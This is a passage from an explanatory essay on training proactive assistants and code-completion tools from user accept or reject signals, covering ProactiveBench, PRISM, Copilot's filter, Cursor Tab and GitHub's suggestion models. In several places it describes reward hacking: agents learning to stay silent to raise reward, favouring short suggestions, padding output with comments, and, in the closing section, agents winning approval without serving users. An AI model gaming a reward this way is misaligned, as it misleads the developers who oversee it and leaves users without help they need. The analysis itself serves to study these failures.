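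Reinforcement learning with the ProactiveBench reward model might first teach an agent to stay silent more often, since this would raise its average reward. In the four runs with many silences (Claude 3 Sonnet and the three agents that made one offer after feedback), the reward model accepted between 59% and 64% of the silences. It accepted only about 50% of the tuned agents' offers. If the agent stopped making offers altogether, it would no longer get feedback on which offers are welcome.

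A high test score offers limited protection against this. The ProactiveBench model reasons before giving a verdict. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such reward models consistently beat answer-only models on validation tasks, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers optimise a policy against them.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual precaution of penalizing drift from the original policy did not improve the trade-off. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

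Training a new reward model on fresh labels along the way should help more. If $k$ successive reward models each guide the policy over a distance of $d/k$, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k),$$

which is $\beta d \ln k$ more than with a single reward model. This is a calculation and not an experimental result. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time and that the distances add up.

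The gold model in these experiments is right by definition. In ProactiveBench, there is a further gap between the annotators' verdicts and what actual users want, and the formulas don't account for this gap.

### How far a limited number of labels can go

More labels make a reward model harder to exploit, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating the two. In their experiments, four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. Training the ProactiveBench reward model for five epochs is therefore probably no substitute for more labels.

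Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a formula that includes the number of labels. In their model, the true rewards of possible outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ pairwise comparisons, and with a limit of $K$ on the divergence from the original policy, the average gain in true reward is at most

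$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels say nothing about any other output, so the best a policy can do is choose the best of these $2pM$. The expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ above the average, which grows very slowly with $n$.

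Suppose there are 1,640 comparisons, the number of training entries in ProactiveBench, and $p = 0.1$. The logarithm is then about 5.8 and the gain is at most $3.4\sigma$. Allowing a divergence above 5.8 would not raise this limit, but it would give the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to $4.0\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's best achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A plain $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

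The experiments used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Accept or reject labels might behave somewhat differently from comparisons. The formula also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs before learning anything about their rewards. Labels collected on an improving agent's own proposals don't fit this assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

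## PRISM: offering help only when likely acceptance justifies the cost

The tuned ProactiveBench agents made an offer at nearly every event, and the reward model rejected half of those offers. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that separates writing an offer from deciding whether to make it. The agent estimates the probability that the user needs help at this moment, $p_{\text{need}}$, and the probability that the user would accept this particular offer, $p_{\text{accept}}$. A formula turns these probabilities into a decision, so a developer can make the agent offer help more or less often without retraining it.

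### A threshold that depends on need

Let $C_{\text{FA}}$ be the cost of an offer that the user rejects, and $C_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of staying silent when the user needs help and would have accepted it. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then

$$\text{offer: } (1-p_{\text{accept}})\,C_{\text{FA}} \qquad\qquad \text{silence: } p_{\text{accept}}\,p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}$$

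The agent makes the offer if that costs no more than silence, which rearranges to

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}}.$$

In the example of John's email, assume the two costs are equal. If the user probably wants help with scheduling ($p_{\text{need}} = 0.9$), the acceptance threshold is $1/1.9 \approx 0.53$. If the user usually arranges meetings alone ($p_{\text{need}} = 0.2$), it is $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. PRISM would make an offer with a 70% chance of acceptance in the first case but not in the second. Doubling the cost of missed help would lower the thresholds to 0.36 and 0.71.

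PRISM keeps the costs constant during use. Fu and colleagues call this a limitation, because missed help costs more near a deadline and an interruption costs less when the user is visibly stuck. (Cursor Tab builds a similar threshold into the reward it trains on.)

Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that need and acceptance are independent, but in the ProactiveBench labels, accepting an offer automatically marks the user as needing help. The probability that an offer is both needed and acceptable is then $p_{\text{accept}}$, and the threshold becomes $C_{\text{FA}}/(C_{\text{FA}}+C_{\text{FN}})$ however large the need is. A separate need estimate helps only if people accept offers they don't need, which Fu and colleagues say often happens with badly timed suggestions.

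According to an appendix to the paper, the code sets the threshold at $p_{\text{need}}C_{\text{FN}}/(C_{\text{FA}} + p_{\text{need}}C_{\text{FN}})$, and all reported results used this formula. The formula is backwards because it raises the threshold as need increases. With equal costs, the threshold would be 0.17 at a need of 0.2 and 0.47 at a need of 0.9. However, recall fell from 100% to 89.62% when the researchers raised the cost of false alarms from a quarter of the cost of missed help to 1.2 times that cost. The correct formula predicts this fall, while the reversed one predicts a rise, so the mistake may be only in the appendix.

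### A slower second look

PRISM usually decides quickly, but if $p_{\text{accept}}$ is within 0.1 of the threshold, the agent first makes a slower pass with more reasoning, including counterfactual checks. In the example with a threshold of 0.53, the slow pass would run when $p_{\text{accept}}$ is between 0.43 and 0.63. About 11% of events went through the slow pass. The table gives the average number of tokens per event and the 95th-percentile delay.

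| Strategy | F1 score | Tokens | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 83.09% | 510 | 176 ms |
| Always slow | 86.79% | 693 | 312 ms |
| Slow only near the threshold | 88.15% | 541 | 196 ms |

Surprisingly, using the slow pass only near the threshold scored better than always using it, but the 88.15% F1 behind that result is doubtful. Fu and colleagues report results for different cost ratios in two tables, which give the same F1 for every ratio except the one used here, where one table gives 84.44% instead. With that figure, using the slow pass near the threshold adds 1.4 points rather than 5.1 and scores worse than always using it. They also chose the margin of 0.1 because it scored best in these experiments, which would inflate the score if they used the same events to choose the margin and measure the result.

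### Learning from a teacher's best examples

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, generated the training examples by running the whole PRISM procedure on unlabelled records of user activity. Fu and colleagues ranked its outputs by a score that rewards acceptance and penalises miscalibrated probabilities, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the best 1,800 examples for three epochs. Each example includes the two probabilities as well as the offer, so Qwen3-8B learns to estimate them too.

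This resembles the filtering in ProactiveBench, except that a good offer can now be excluded because the teacher misjudged how welcome it would be. The benefit of the ranking is smaller than the paper suggests. Fu and colleagues report an F1 score of 76.09% for a student trained on the unfiltered examples and 86.61% for PRISM. But the unfiltered student's recall of 100% and precision of 72.43% give an F1 score of 84.0%. The 76.09% fits the next row of the table, which reports a different training method, and probably ended up in both rows by accident. With the corrected score, the gain from filtering is 2.6 points instead of 10.5.

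### Why calibration matters

If a model is well calibrated, users accept about 70% of the offers it gives a 70% chance of acceptance. *Expected calibration error* measures how far a model is from perfect calibration. It groups predictions into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual acceptance rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

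Temperature scaling is a simple correction after training. It divides the model's score $z$ by a constant $T$ before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(z/T)$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them away from it. Fu and colleagues settled on 0.5 for need and 0.7 for acceptance, which means the student's estimates had been too close to 50%. Calibration error fell from 21.5% to 12.2% for need and from 13.2% to 7.4% for acceptance.

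Suppose the costs are equal and the student estimates a need of 0.70 and an acceptance probability of 0.56. The threshold is 0.59, so the agent stays silent. Scaling raises the estimates to 0.84 and 0.59 and lowers the threshold to 0.54, so the agent makes the offer. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, scaling would have made no difference, because it never moves a probability across 0.5. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small model that decides when an agent should speak. Scaling cut the model's calibration error from 0.336 to 0.227 but changed none of its decisions at the 0.5 threshold.

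An adaptive threshold can also make decisions worse, because errors in the need estimate shift the threshold. If the true need is 0.9 and the model estimates 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.83 and the agent withholds many welcome offers. Fu and colleagues compared three rules on Qwen3-8B before any training or calibration. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 score of 80.74%, the adaptive threshold 70.29%, and a threshold based only on the costs 46.83%. The adaptive rule also had a higher false-alarm rate than the fixed one (31.70% versus 28.23%).

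Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration and say that the adaptive threshold works better than a fixed one after training. However, their main results don't include the trained agent with a fixed threshold, the comparison needed to support this claim.

Another experiment removed one probability at a time from the trained agent. Acceptance alone gave an F1 score of 63.19%, need alone gave 81.72%, and the two together gave 85.12%, or 86.61% after calibration. This is weaker evidence for using both than it appears, because the researchers removed the need estimate by setting $p_{\text{need}}$ to 1, which lowers the threshold as far as it will go and lets more offers through. Acceptance alone might have done much better with a higher threshold.

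Need is also hard to predict from computer activity. Liu and colleagues used ProactiveBench to compare nine ways of deciding when to speak. Their best model scores a random event that calls for help above a random event that doesn't 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### An agent that almost never stays silent

On ProactiveBench, PRISM had an F1 score of 86.61% and a false alarm ratio of 22.94%, compared with 66.47% and 50.22% for the tuned Qwen2 agent. The next table shows what PRISM and its teacher did. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages and match them to within a tenth of a percentage point.

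| Agent and judge | Accepted offers | Rejected offers | Correct silences | Missed needs | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, language models | 157 | 60 | 13 | 3 | 83.28% |
| PRISM, language models | 178 | 53 | 0 | 2 | 86.61% |
| PRISM, human volunteers | 168 | 59 | 1 | 1 | 84.85% |

PRISM made an offer at 231 of 233 events, and both of its silences were wrong. The same calculation suggests that Qwen3-8B stayed silent at about 40% of events before training, so training made it more talkative. PRISM's low false alarm ratio therefore comes from having more of its offers accepted and owes nothing to restraint. (The experiments with other cost ratios imply silence at about a third of events, but several of their F1 scores don't follow from the precision and recall next to them.)

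Such an agent can easily do well on this test. According to Liu and colleagues, silence was acceptable under the human annotations at about 51% of the test events, but annotators rejected every offer at only about 14%. At the other events where silence was acceptable (37% of the total), a suitable offer was acceptable too, but only the offer counts toward the F1 score.

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a memory system that tracks what the user intends to do later. The model's F1 score on ProactiveBench rose from 17% to 74%, but its accuracy, which also counts the times it was right to stay silent, rose only from 67.0% to 68.2%.

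### A better agent or a different judge?

Fu and colleagues scored PRISM by a majority vote of three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) instead of the ProactiveBench reward model. But the figures for the older agents in their results table are identical to those that Lu and colleagues published using the reward model. The 20-point gain over the tuned Qwen2 agent therefore reflects both a better agent and a different judge.

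DeepSeek-R1's score gives some idea of the mixture. Without any training for this task, it scored 16.8 points more than the tuned Qwen2 agent. PRISM scored only 3.3 points more than DeepSeek-R1, an existing model scored in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 may well make much better offers than a tuned model with 7 billion parameters, but the table can't show how much better.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models using the original reward model as judge. Plain Qwen3-8B scored 26.14%, compared with 73.34% in PRISM's table. The prompts may account for part of this gap, since the model's score rose to 55.32% when Liu and colleagues told it to make one short offer that names something concrete. Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable model, scored only 74.44% with the standard prompt. Their best system, which combined Opus with a small model that decides when to speak and picks out relevant files and programs,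 reached 79.86%.

It would be surprising if an agent with 8 billion parameters really beat all of these, so the voting models are probably more lenient than the reward model. Scoring PRISM's offers with the original reward model, which is public, would show how much of the gain remains.

### Can three language models replace a trained reward model?

There was reason to doubt the vote because GPT-4o on its own had accepted 119 of the 120 entries in the reward model's test. Fu and colleagues checked the vote against seven volunteers, including students of programming, marketing and business, on 229 events. It matched the volunteers' majority verdict on 89.1% of the events, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. These figures imply chance agreement of about 62%, which would be expected if the vote and the volunteers' majority each accepted about three quarters of the proposals. If so, a judge that accepted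 everything would have agreed with the volunteers about 75% of the time, clearly less often than the vote did.

The trained reward model gave 110 correct verdicts out of 120, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.83. A vote of general-purpose models came fairly close without needing any labels for training. The comparison is rough because the proposals and the people were different, and the reward model had learned from labels collected in the same way as those in its test.

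Adding more models may not help much. Fu and colleagues also tested two panels with no model in common: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in one, and DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and Llama-3-70B in the other. The panels disagreed with the volunteers on 21 and 25 events respectively, but with each other on only 20, so both disagreed with the volunteers on the same 13 events. If their errors were independent, they would have overlapped on only about two. Language models evidently share some misjudgments about what people want, or the volunteers' verdicts on those events were unusual.

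DeepSeek-R1 was an awkward choice of judge because it also taught PRISM. This seems to have mattered little, since the panel without it scored PRISM at 86.05% and DeepSeek-R1 at 82.92%, almost the same gap as with it on the panel. It is also unclear which models produced the headline scores, because the paper lists the same two scores under the panel with Kimi-K2 and Llama.

The choice of judge also affects the agent, because Fu and colleagues calibrated its probabilities on verdicts from language models. As a result, $p_{\text{accept}}$ predicts what those models would accept. It probably slightly overestimates how often people would accept, since the volunteers rejected 25.91% of PRISM's offers and the language models rejected 22.94%.

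### What the volunteers preferred

The human evaluation compares PRISM and DeepSeek-R1 on equal terms. Under the volunteers' majority verdicts, PRISM scored 84.85% with a false alarm ratio of 25.91%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.05% with a false alarm ratio of 29.70%. If the verdicts on the two agents were independent, a difference in false alarm ratios at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

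Fu and colleagues report a significance test only for the language models' verdicts, by which PRISM is 3.4 points more accurate than DeepSeek-R1, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 5.8. For the interval to be that narrow, PRISM must have been right at practically every event where DeepSeek-R1 was right, and at eight more. That is possible but unexpected, because each model writes its own offers.

The volunteers' judgments are consistent with the small student model roughly matching its much larger teacher, which would be useful for software that has to run all day. The volunteers did not judge the tuned ProactiveBench agents, so PRISM's gain over those agents has not been checked against human judgment.

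## Cursor Tab: training on the suggestions that programmers accept

Coding tools can collect verdicts from their own users during normal work. GitHub Copilot and Cursor suggest code in the editor as the programmer types. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion and usually keeps typing to reject it. Cursor's version, also called Tab, runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, whereas ProactiveBench contains 5,280 verdicts in total.

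Each suggestion gets one label, from the only person who saw it, so there is no vote among labellers and no outsider has to guess what the programmer needed. A new example also costs almost nothing, which removes much of the reason Sheng and colleagues gave for labelling the same example several times. But a keypress, or the lack of one, can mean many things.

### Copilot's filter

Accept or reject labels can be used to train a second model that predicts acceptance, without changing the suggesting model. In 2022 Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered Copilot's editor extension and found what looked like a filter of this kind, described in *copilot internals*. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function. The 11 features included the programming language, whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion,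 and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't request a suggestion from the model.

A closing parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of −0.999, and an opening one had a weight of 0.932. All else equal, a moment that scored 15% after a closing parenthesis would have scored about 55% after an opening one. This makes sense because code that stops at an opening parenthesis is unfinished.

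GitHub's training target for the filter is unknown. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it predicted whether the user would accept a suggestion. The filter ran before any suggestion existed, so it could only estimate whether the moment was a good one for making a suggestion.

### When a suggestion is worth the interruption

The most detailed study of such filters is by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. They start from the programmer's time. Let $V$ be the time it takes to check a suggestion, $L$ the wait for it to appear, $E$ the editing needed after accepting it, and $W$ the time to write the code without it. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected times are

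$$\text{shown: } L + V + pE + (1-p)W \qquad\qquad \text{hidden: } W.$$

Showing the suggestion saves time if

$$p > P^* = \frac{V + L}{W - E}.$$

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check, and accepting it leaves 8 seconds of editing instead of 20 seconds of writing. Then $P^* = 3/12$, or 25%. A longer suggestion that takes 6 seconds to check and would save 60 seconds if accepted is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 10%.

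These times are very hard to predict. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, so they instead predicted only acceptance and hid suggestions whose predicted probability of acceptance was below a chosen threshold.

The data came from 535 Microsoft employees who used Copilot for Python over two weeks. The logs cover about 1,675 hours of work and 168,807 suggestions, of which the programmers accepted roughly a fifth. Continuing to type counted as a rejection.

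The filter has two stages. The first model uses the code and the programmer's recent actions to predict whether the programmer would reject a suggestion. Someone who has just rejected 30 in a row, for example, will probably reject the next one. If the model is confident enough of a rejection, Copilot doesn't generate a suggestion, which saves computing time. Otherwise Copilot generates one, and a second model decides whether to show it.

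A model with access to the suggestion ranked a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 78% of the time for programmers it hadn't seen in training. A model without information about the suggestion did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter like the one in Thakkar's analysis, which judges only the moment and not the suggestion, is therefore at a large disadvantage.

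Mozannar and colleagues then applied the filter to logs it had not been trained on. The table gives two of their settings. The last two columns are calculated from their figures and the 22.5% accept rate in the test data.

| Suggestions hidden | Share of these that programmers had rejected | Accepted suggestions lost | Accept rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | 22.5% |
| 25.3% | 94.7% | 6% | 28.3% |
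| 52.9% | 91.3% | 20% | 38.0% |

The first filter also avoided generating 12.9% of the suggestions. For the second filter, the paper gives an accept rate of 45.6%, which appears to be a mistake. This filter hides $52.9\% \times 8.7\% = 4.6\%$ of all suggestions even though programmers would have accepted them. Out of every 100 suggestions, that leaves 47.1 shown and 17.9 accepted, an accept rate of 38.0%. The paper's formula instead subtracts 4.6% of the *accepted* suggestions, which is a much smaller number.

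GitHub added a minimal version of this method to Copilot after the researchers presented their work. The study only replays old logs, so it can't show whether programmers finish their work sooner with the filter.

It also found a limit on how well any such filter can do. In an earlier experiment, 21 programmers had reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labeled each with what they had been doing at the time, choosing from 12 activities such as thinking about their code. A model given the activity predicted acceptance with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for one without it. Editors normally can't observe the activity. Many rejections evidently depend on what the programmer was doing, so programmers can reject a suggestion even when it is good.

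### A reward with a threshold built in

Cursor announced a different approach in September 2025. Jackson and colleagues thought a separate filter could work, but it wouldn't use the Tab model's detailed internal representation of the code. They decided to train the Tab model itself to withhold some suggestions.

Their example reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

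$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes a suggestion in those cases and otherwise stays silent. The same construction works for any threshold $t$. With $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection, the expected reward is

$$(1-t)p - t(1-p) = p - t.$$

At the 25% threshold, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. PRISM's developers can adjust a similar trade-off at any time, but Cursor would have to train its model further to change this one.

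The threshold is a minimum for each suggestion, not a target for the average. If acceptance probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model that showed every suggestion above 25% would have an accept rate of 62.5%.

Unlike in ProactiveBench, nobody has to label silence here, because it always earns 0 whether or not the user needed help. When the model misses an opportunity to help, it already forgoes the positive reward it could have earned.

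This reward works better with one programmer's label per suggestion than with a majority vote. Suppose 30% of programmers would accept a suggestion. With single labels, its expected reward is $0.30 - 0.25 = 0.05$, so the model learns to show it. If three programmers voted on each suggestion, the majority would accept it only 21.6% of the time, so the expected reward would be negative and the model would learn not to show it.

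Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

No single threshold suits all developers. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) report in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* that some developers wanted fewer suggestions from Copilot while others wanted it to do more. GitHub now lets users choose from three modes.

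### The policy gradient

A programmer's keypress is not a formula that Cursor can differentiate, so training needs another way to find out which parameter changes would raise the reward. Policy gradient methods provide one. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward. The policy gradient theorem, in the form that applies here, is

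$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes the chosen action more likely. The size of the reward scales the step, and its sign determines whether the step follows this direction or reverses it. Averaged over many suggestions, these steps point towards a higher reward.

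Take a model that has only one possible suggestion in some situation and shows it with probability $q = \sigma(\theta)$. An acceptance then changes $\theta$ in proportion to $0.75(1-q)$, a rejection in proportion to $-0.25(1-q)$, and silence not at all. The average is

$$q(1-q)(p - 0.25).$$

If $q = 0.5$ and users accept 40% of the time, each acceptance contributes 0.375, each rejection contributes −0.125, and the average over all moments is 0.0375, so the model will show the suggestion more often. The model doesn't have to output an estimate of $p$, although Jackson and colleagues presume that it learns something like one internally.

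The factor $q(1-q)$ also makes learning slow when the model rarely shows a suggestion in this situation. At $q = 0.01$, the average step is about 25 times smaller than at $q = 0.5$. A model that wrongly learned to hold back gets few chances to correct the mistake, because only the suggestions it shows can earn a reward. A filter has a similar problem, since users can't accept suggestions it hides.

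### Why the data must be fresh

The expectation in the theorem is over actions that the current model takes. Each update changes the model slightly, so the old logs contain the wrong mix of suggestions. They include many that the new model would no longer make and none of its new mistakes. Cursor therefore needs on-policy data, which means giving each new version to users and recording how they respond.

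Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version of the model and collect the data for the next training step. Tab receives 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, though not all lead to a suggestion. Most language model developers instead train on fixed data sets or paid labels and release a new model every few months.

Frequent updates also help when verdicts depend on the model's current behaviour, as they did in the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. Cursor later applied a similar method to its coding agent, according to Cursor's *real time rl for composer*.

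### Fewer suggestions, but as many accepted

The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate is 28% higher. Assuming that both are relative changes measured over similar work, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved:

$$0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01.$$

The gain comes from fewer rejections. Cursor doesn't give the accept rate itself, but suppose programmers accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487, or by 30%. Under the example reward, the total would rise from 50 to about 106.

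If a perfect filter had hidden 21% of the old model's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the accept rate would have risen by $1/0.79 - 1$, or 27%. Cursor's model did about as well. The filter in the Microsoft study raised the accept rate by 26% but lost 6% of the accepted suggestions. The comparison is loose because the tools and users were different, but it supports the idea that a model can learn when to withhold suggestions without losing many useful ones.

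It is less clear how much of this came from reinforcement learning, because Jackson and colleagues compare two models without describing everything that changed between them. They also don't report whether the accepted suggestions were as long as before. If the new model's suggestions were shorter, the same number of acceptances would mean less accepted code.

### Ten seconds without a keypress

The developers of RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, built an open version of Cursor's method and described it in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). They modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to send each accept or reject decision to a training server. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

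A programmer who lets ten seconds pass may dislike the suggestion, or may be reading it, thinking about something else or answering a colleague. RLinf's label merges ignoring a suggestion with disliking it, whereas the ProactiveBench demo treated ignoring an offer as a separate response. A programmer who uses the idea of a suggestion but types it differently also counts as rejecting it, even though the suggestion helped.

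These errors don't simply average out. Suppose programmers let a share $d$ of the suggestions they would have accepted time out. The recorded accept rate is then $p(1-d)$, and a model trained with threshold $t$ makes a suggestion only if

$$p > \frac{t}{1-d}.$$

For a single line, $d$ might be 5%, which raises a 25% threshold to 26%. For a long function that takes a while to read, $d$ might be 50%, which raises the same threshold to 50%, so the timer would cause the model to learn to avoid long suggestions.

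Acceptances can mislead too, since people sometimes press Tab and then delete or rewrite the code. Thakkar found that Copilot's extension in 2022 checked for this at five points between 15 seconds and 10 minutes after an acceptance. It counted a suggestion as still present if the word-level differences were less than half the suggestion's length.

RLinf's method has only one suggestion and one accept or reject label per request to learn from, so it can't use GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several outputs for the same request. It instead uses a simplified form of PPO in which the reward alone determines the direction of each update. PPO limits how far one batch of data can change the model, which matters when the data are this noisy.

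The published results, however, contain no human verdicts. RLinf didn't have enough users, so it had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 score each completion from 0 to 10 instead. Training on 3,000 Python examples raised the average test score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.53 to 6.90. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 6.55. The same judge seems to have supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. RLinf's setup guide, *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, also pairs the automated judge with GRPO, so the result may not test the algorithm intended for user feedback. The reproduction shows how to build such a system, but it is not independent evidence that training on accept or reject labels works.

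### What GitHub rewards instead

GitHub has also used reinforcement learning for its suggestions, but with other signals. Its next edit suggestions, launched in February 2025, propose changes to existing code near the cursor. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, which are finished sets of changes that developers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to change unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests don't show the order in which people make edits, and they contain hardly any examples where the right choice is to make no edit. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and fine-tuned a model on those, which worked much better.

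For the reinforcement learning stage, a large reasoning model grades each suggested edit against written criteria. The criteria cover whether the edit is correct and whether the change is easy to read on screen. The developers keep reading the model's outputs and add criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. A grader can judge edits to any code, even when nobody knows what the programmer did next.

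GitHub uses users' accept or reject decisions later, when it compares a candidate model with the current one in live tests. Over the summer of 2025 it tested nearly thirty candidates but found none good enough to replace the model from May. The table shows how three releases compared with the models they replaced. The last column multiplies the other two changes, as in the calculation for Cursor.

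| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The results of GitHub's May and November releases look very similar to Cursor's. GitHub achieved them by adding training examples in which no edit was needed, adjusting thresholds and improving its data, among other changes. Cursor's figures are therefore good evidence that its method works, but not that a developer needs to train on acceptances to get this result.

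*Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a GitHub model that learns from what programmers do next to predict where in a file the next edit will be, including places further from the cursor. An early version suggested jumps too often because its training data contained far more jumps than moments when the programmer stayed put. Adding more examples of staying put helped. In a live test, programmers then wrote 23% more code through next edit suggestions than with the standard version, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones.

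The researchers next added reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions close to where the programmer's cursor eventually went and penalized unnecessary jumps. Rejections fell, and the amount of code written through the suggestions rose further. The reward can also score a decision not to suggest a jump, because the recording shows whether the programmer stayed on the same line, so nobody has to be asked. But it treats the programmer's own next move as the right answer, so suggesting a useful edit that the programmer overlooked counts as a mistake.

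GitHub has since merged its separate suggestion models into one. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports that user satisfaction rose even though the new model less often shows grey text at the cursor, the least intrusive kind of suggestion. Users evidently care about more than how intrusive a suggestion is.

### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

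A filter shows or hides a suggestion based on its predicted acceptance. The same prediction could also be used to choose between several suggestions, which is called best-of-N sampling. Mozannar and colleagues warn that choosing this way can make suggestions worse, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion.

Suppose each line is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the programmer accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. A one-line suggestion then has a 90% chance of acceptance, and a seven-line suggestion has a $0.9^7$, or 48%, chance. Picking the suggestion most likely to be accepted therefore always means picking the single line. The accept rate is 90%, but the programmer has to check and accept seven suggestions to get the same code.

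The researchers tested this with a model that predicted acceptance from the code and the suggestion alone. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution off after every token, which gave candidates ranging from the first token to the complete solution. Every candidate was correct as far as it went, so the complete solution was the most useful. When the model was given only the problem description, the candidate with the highest predicted acceptance could be any length. When it was also given one or more lines of the solution, the top candidate ended in the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 of the problems, and was a single token for at least 40.

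Part of this preference could come from the training data, because the model had only seen Copilot's suggestions, and Copilot may have tended to make short ones. The argument about the first line doesn't depend on that, and GitHub reached a similar conclusion in production. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

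Cursor's example reward has the same weakness. At a threshold of 25%, the single line has an expected reward of 0.65 and the seven lines 0.23. Multiplying the reward by the number of lines changes the ranking:

| Lines | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward | Reward × lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.34 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.23 | 1.60 |

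Five lines are now best. This may be why Cursor's real reward takes size into account, although Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula.

GitHub now also measures how many characters programmers accept and keep, so longer suggestions get more credit, but only if they stay in the code. Rewarding length can lead a model to add useless text. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced longer completions padded with comments, and the developers had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

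## Agents that learned to win approval without serving the user

Training on approval makes an agent better at getting approval, which helps users only if they approve of what is good for them. GitHub found that rewarding acceptance could favour short, simple code suggestions. Larger gaps between approval and usefulness led Cursor to change the reward for its coding agent, Composer, and OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Researchers have also deliberately produced such gaps with simulated users. Only the Composer case is entirely about an agent's actions. The GPT-4o and simulated-user cases concern chat replies, except for one simulated setting in which an agent books tickets.

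### Composer's broken tool calls and unneeded questions

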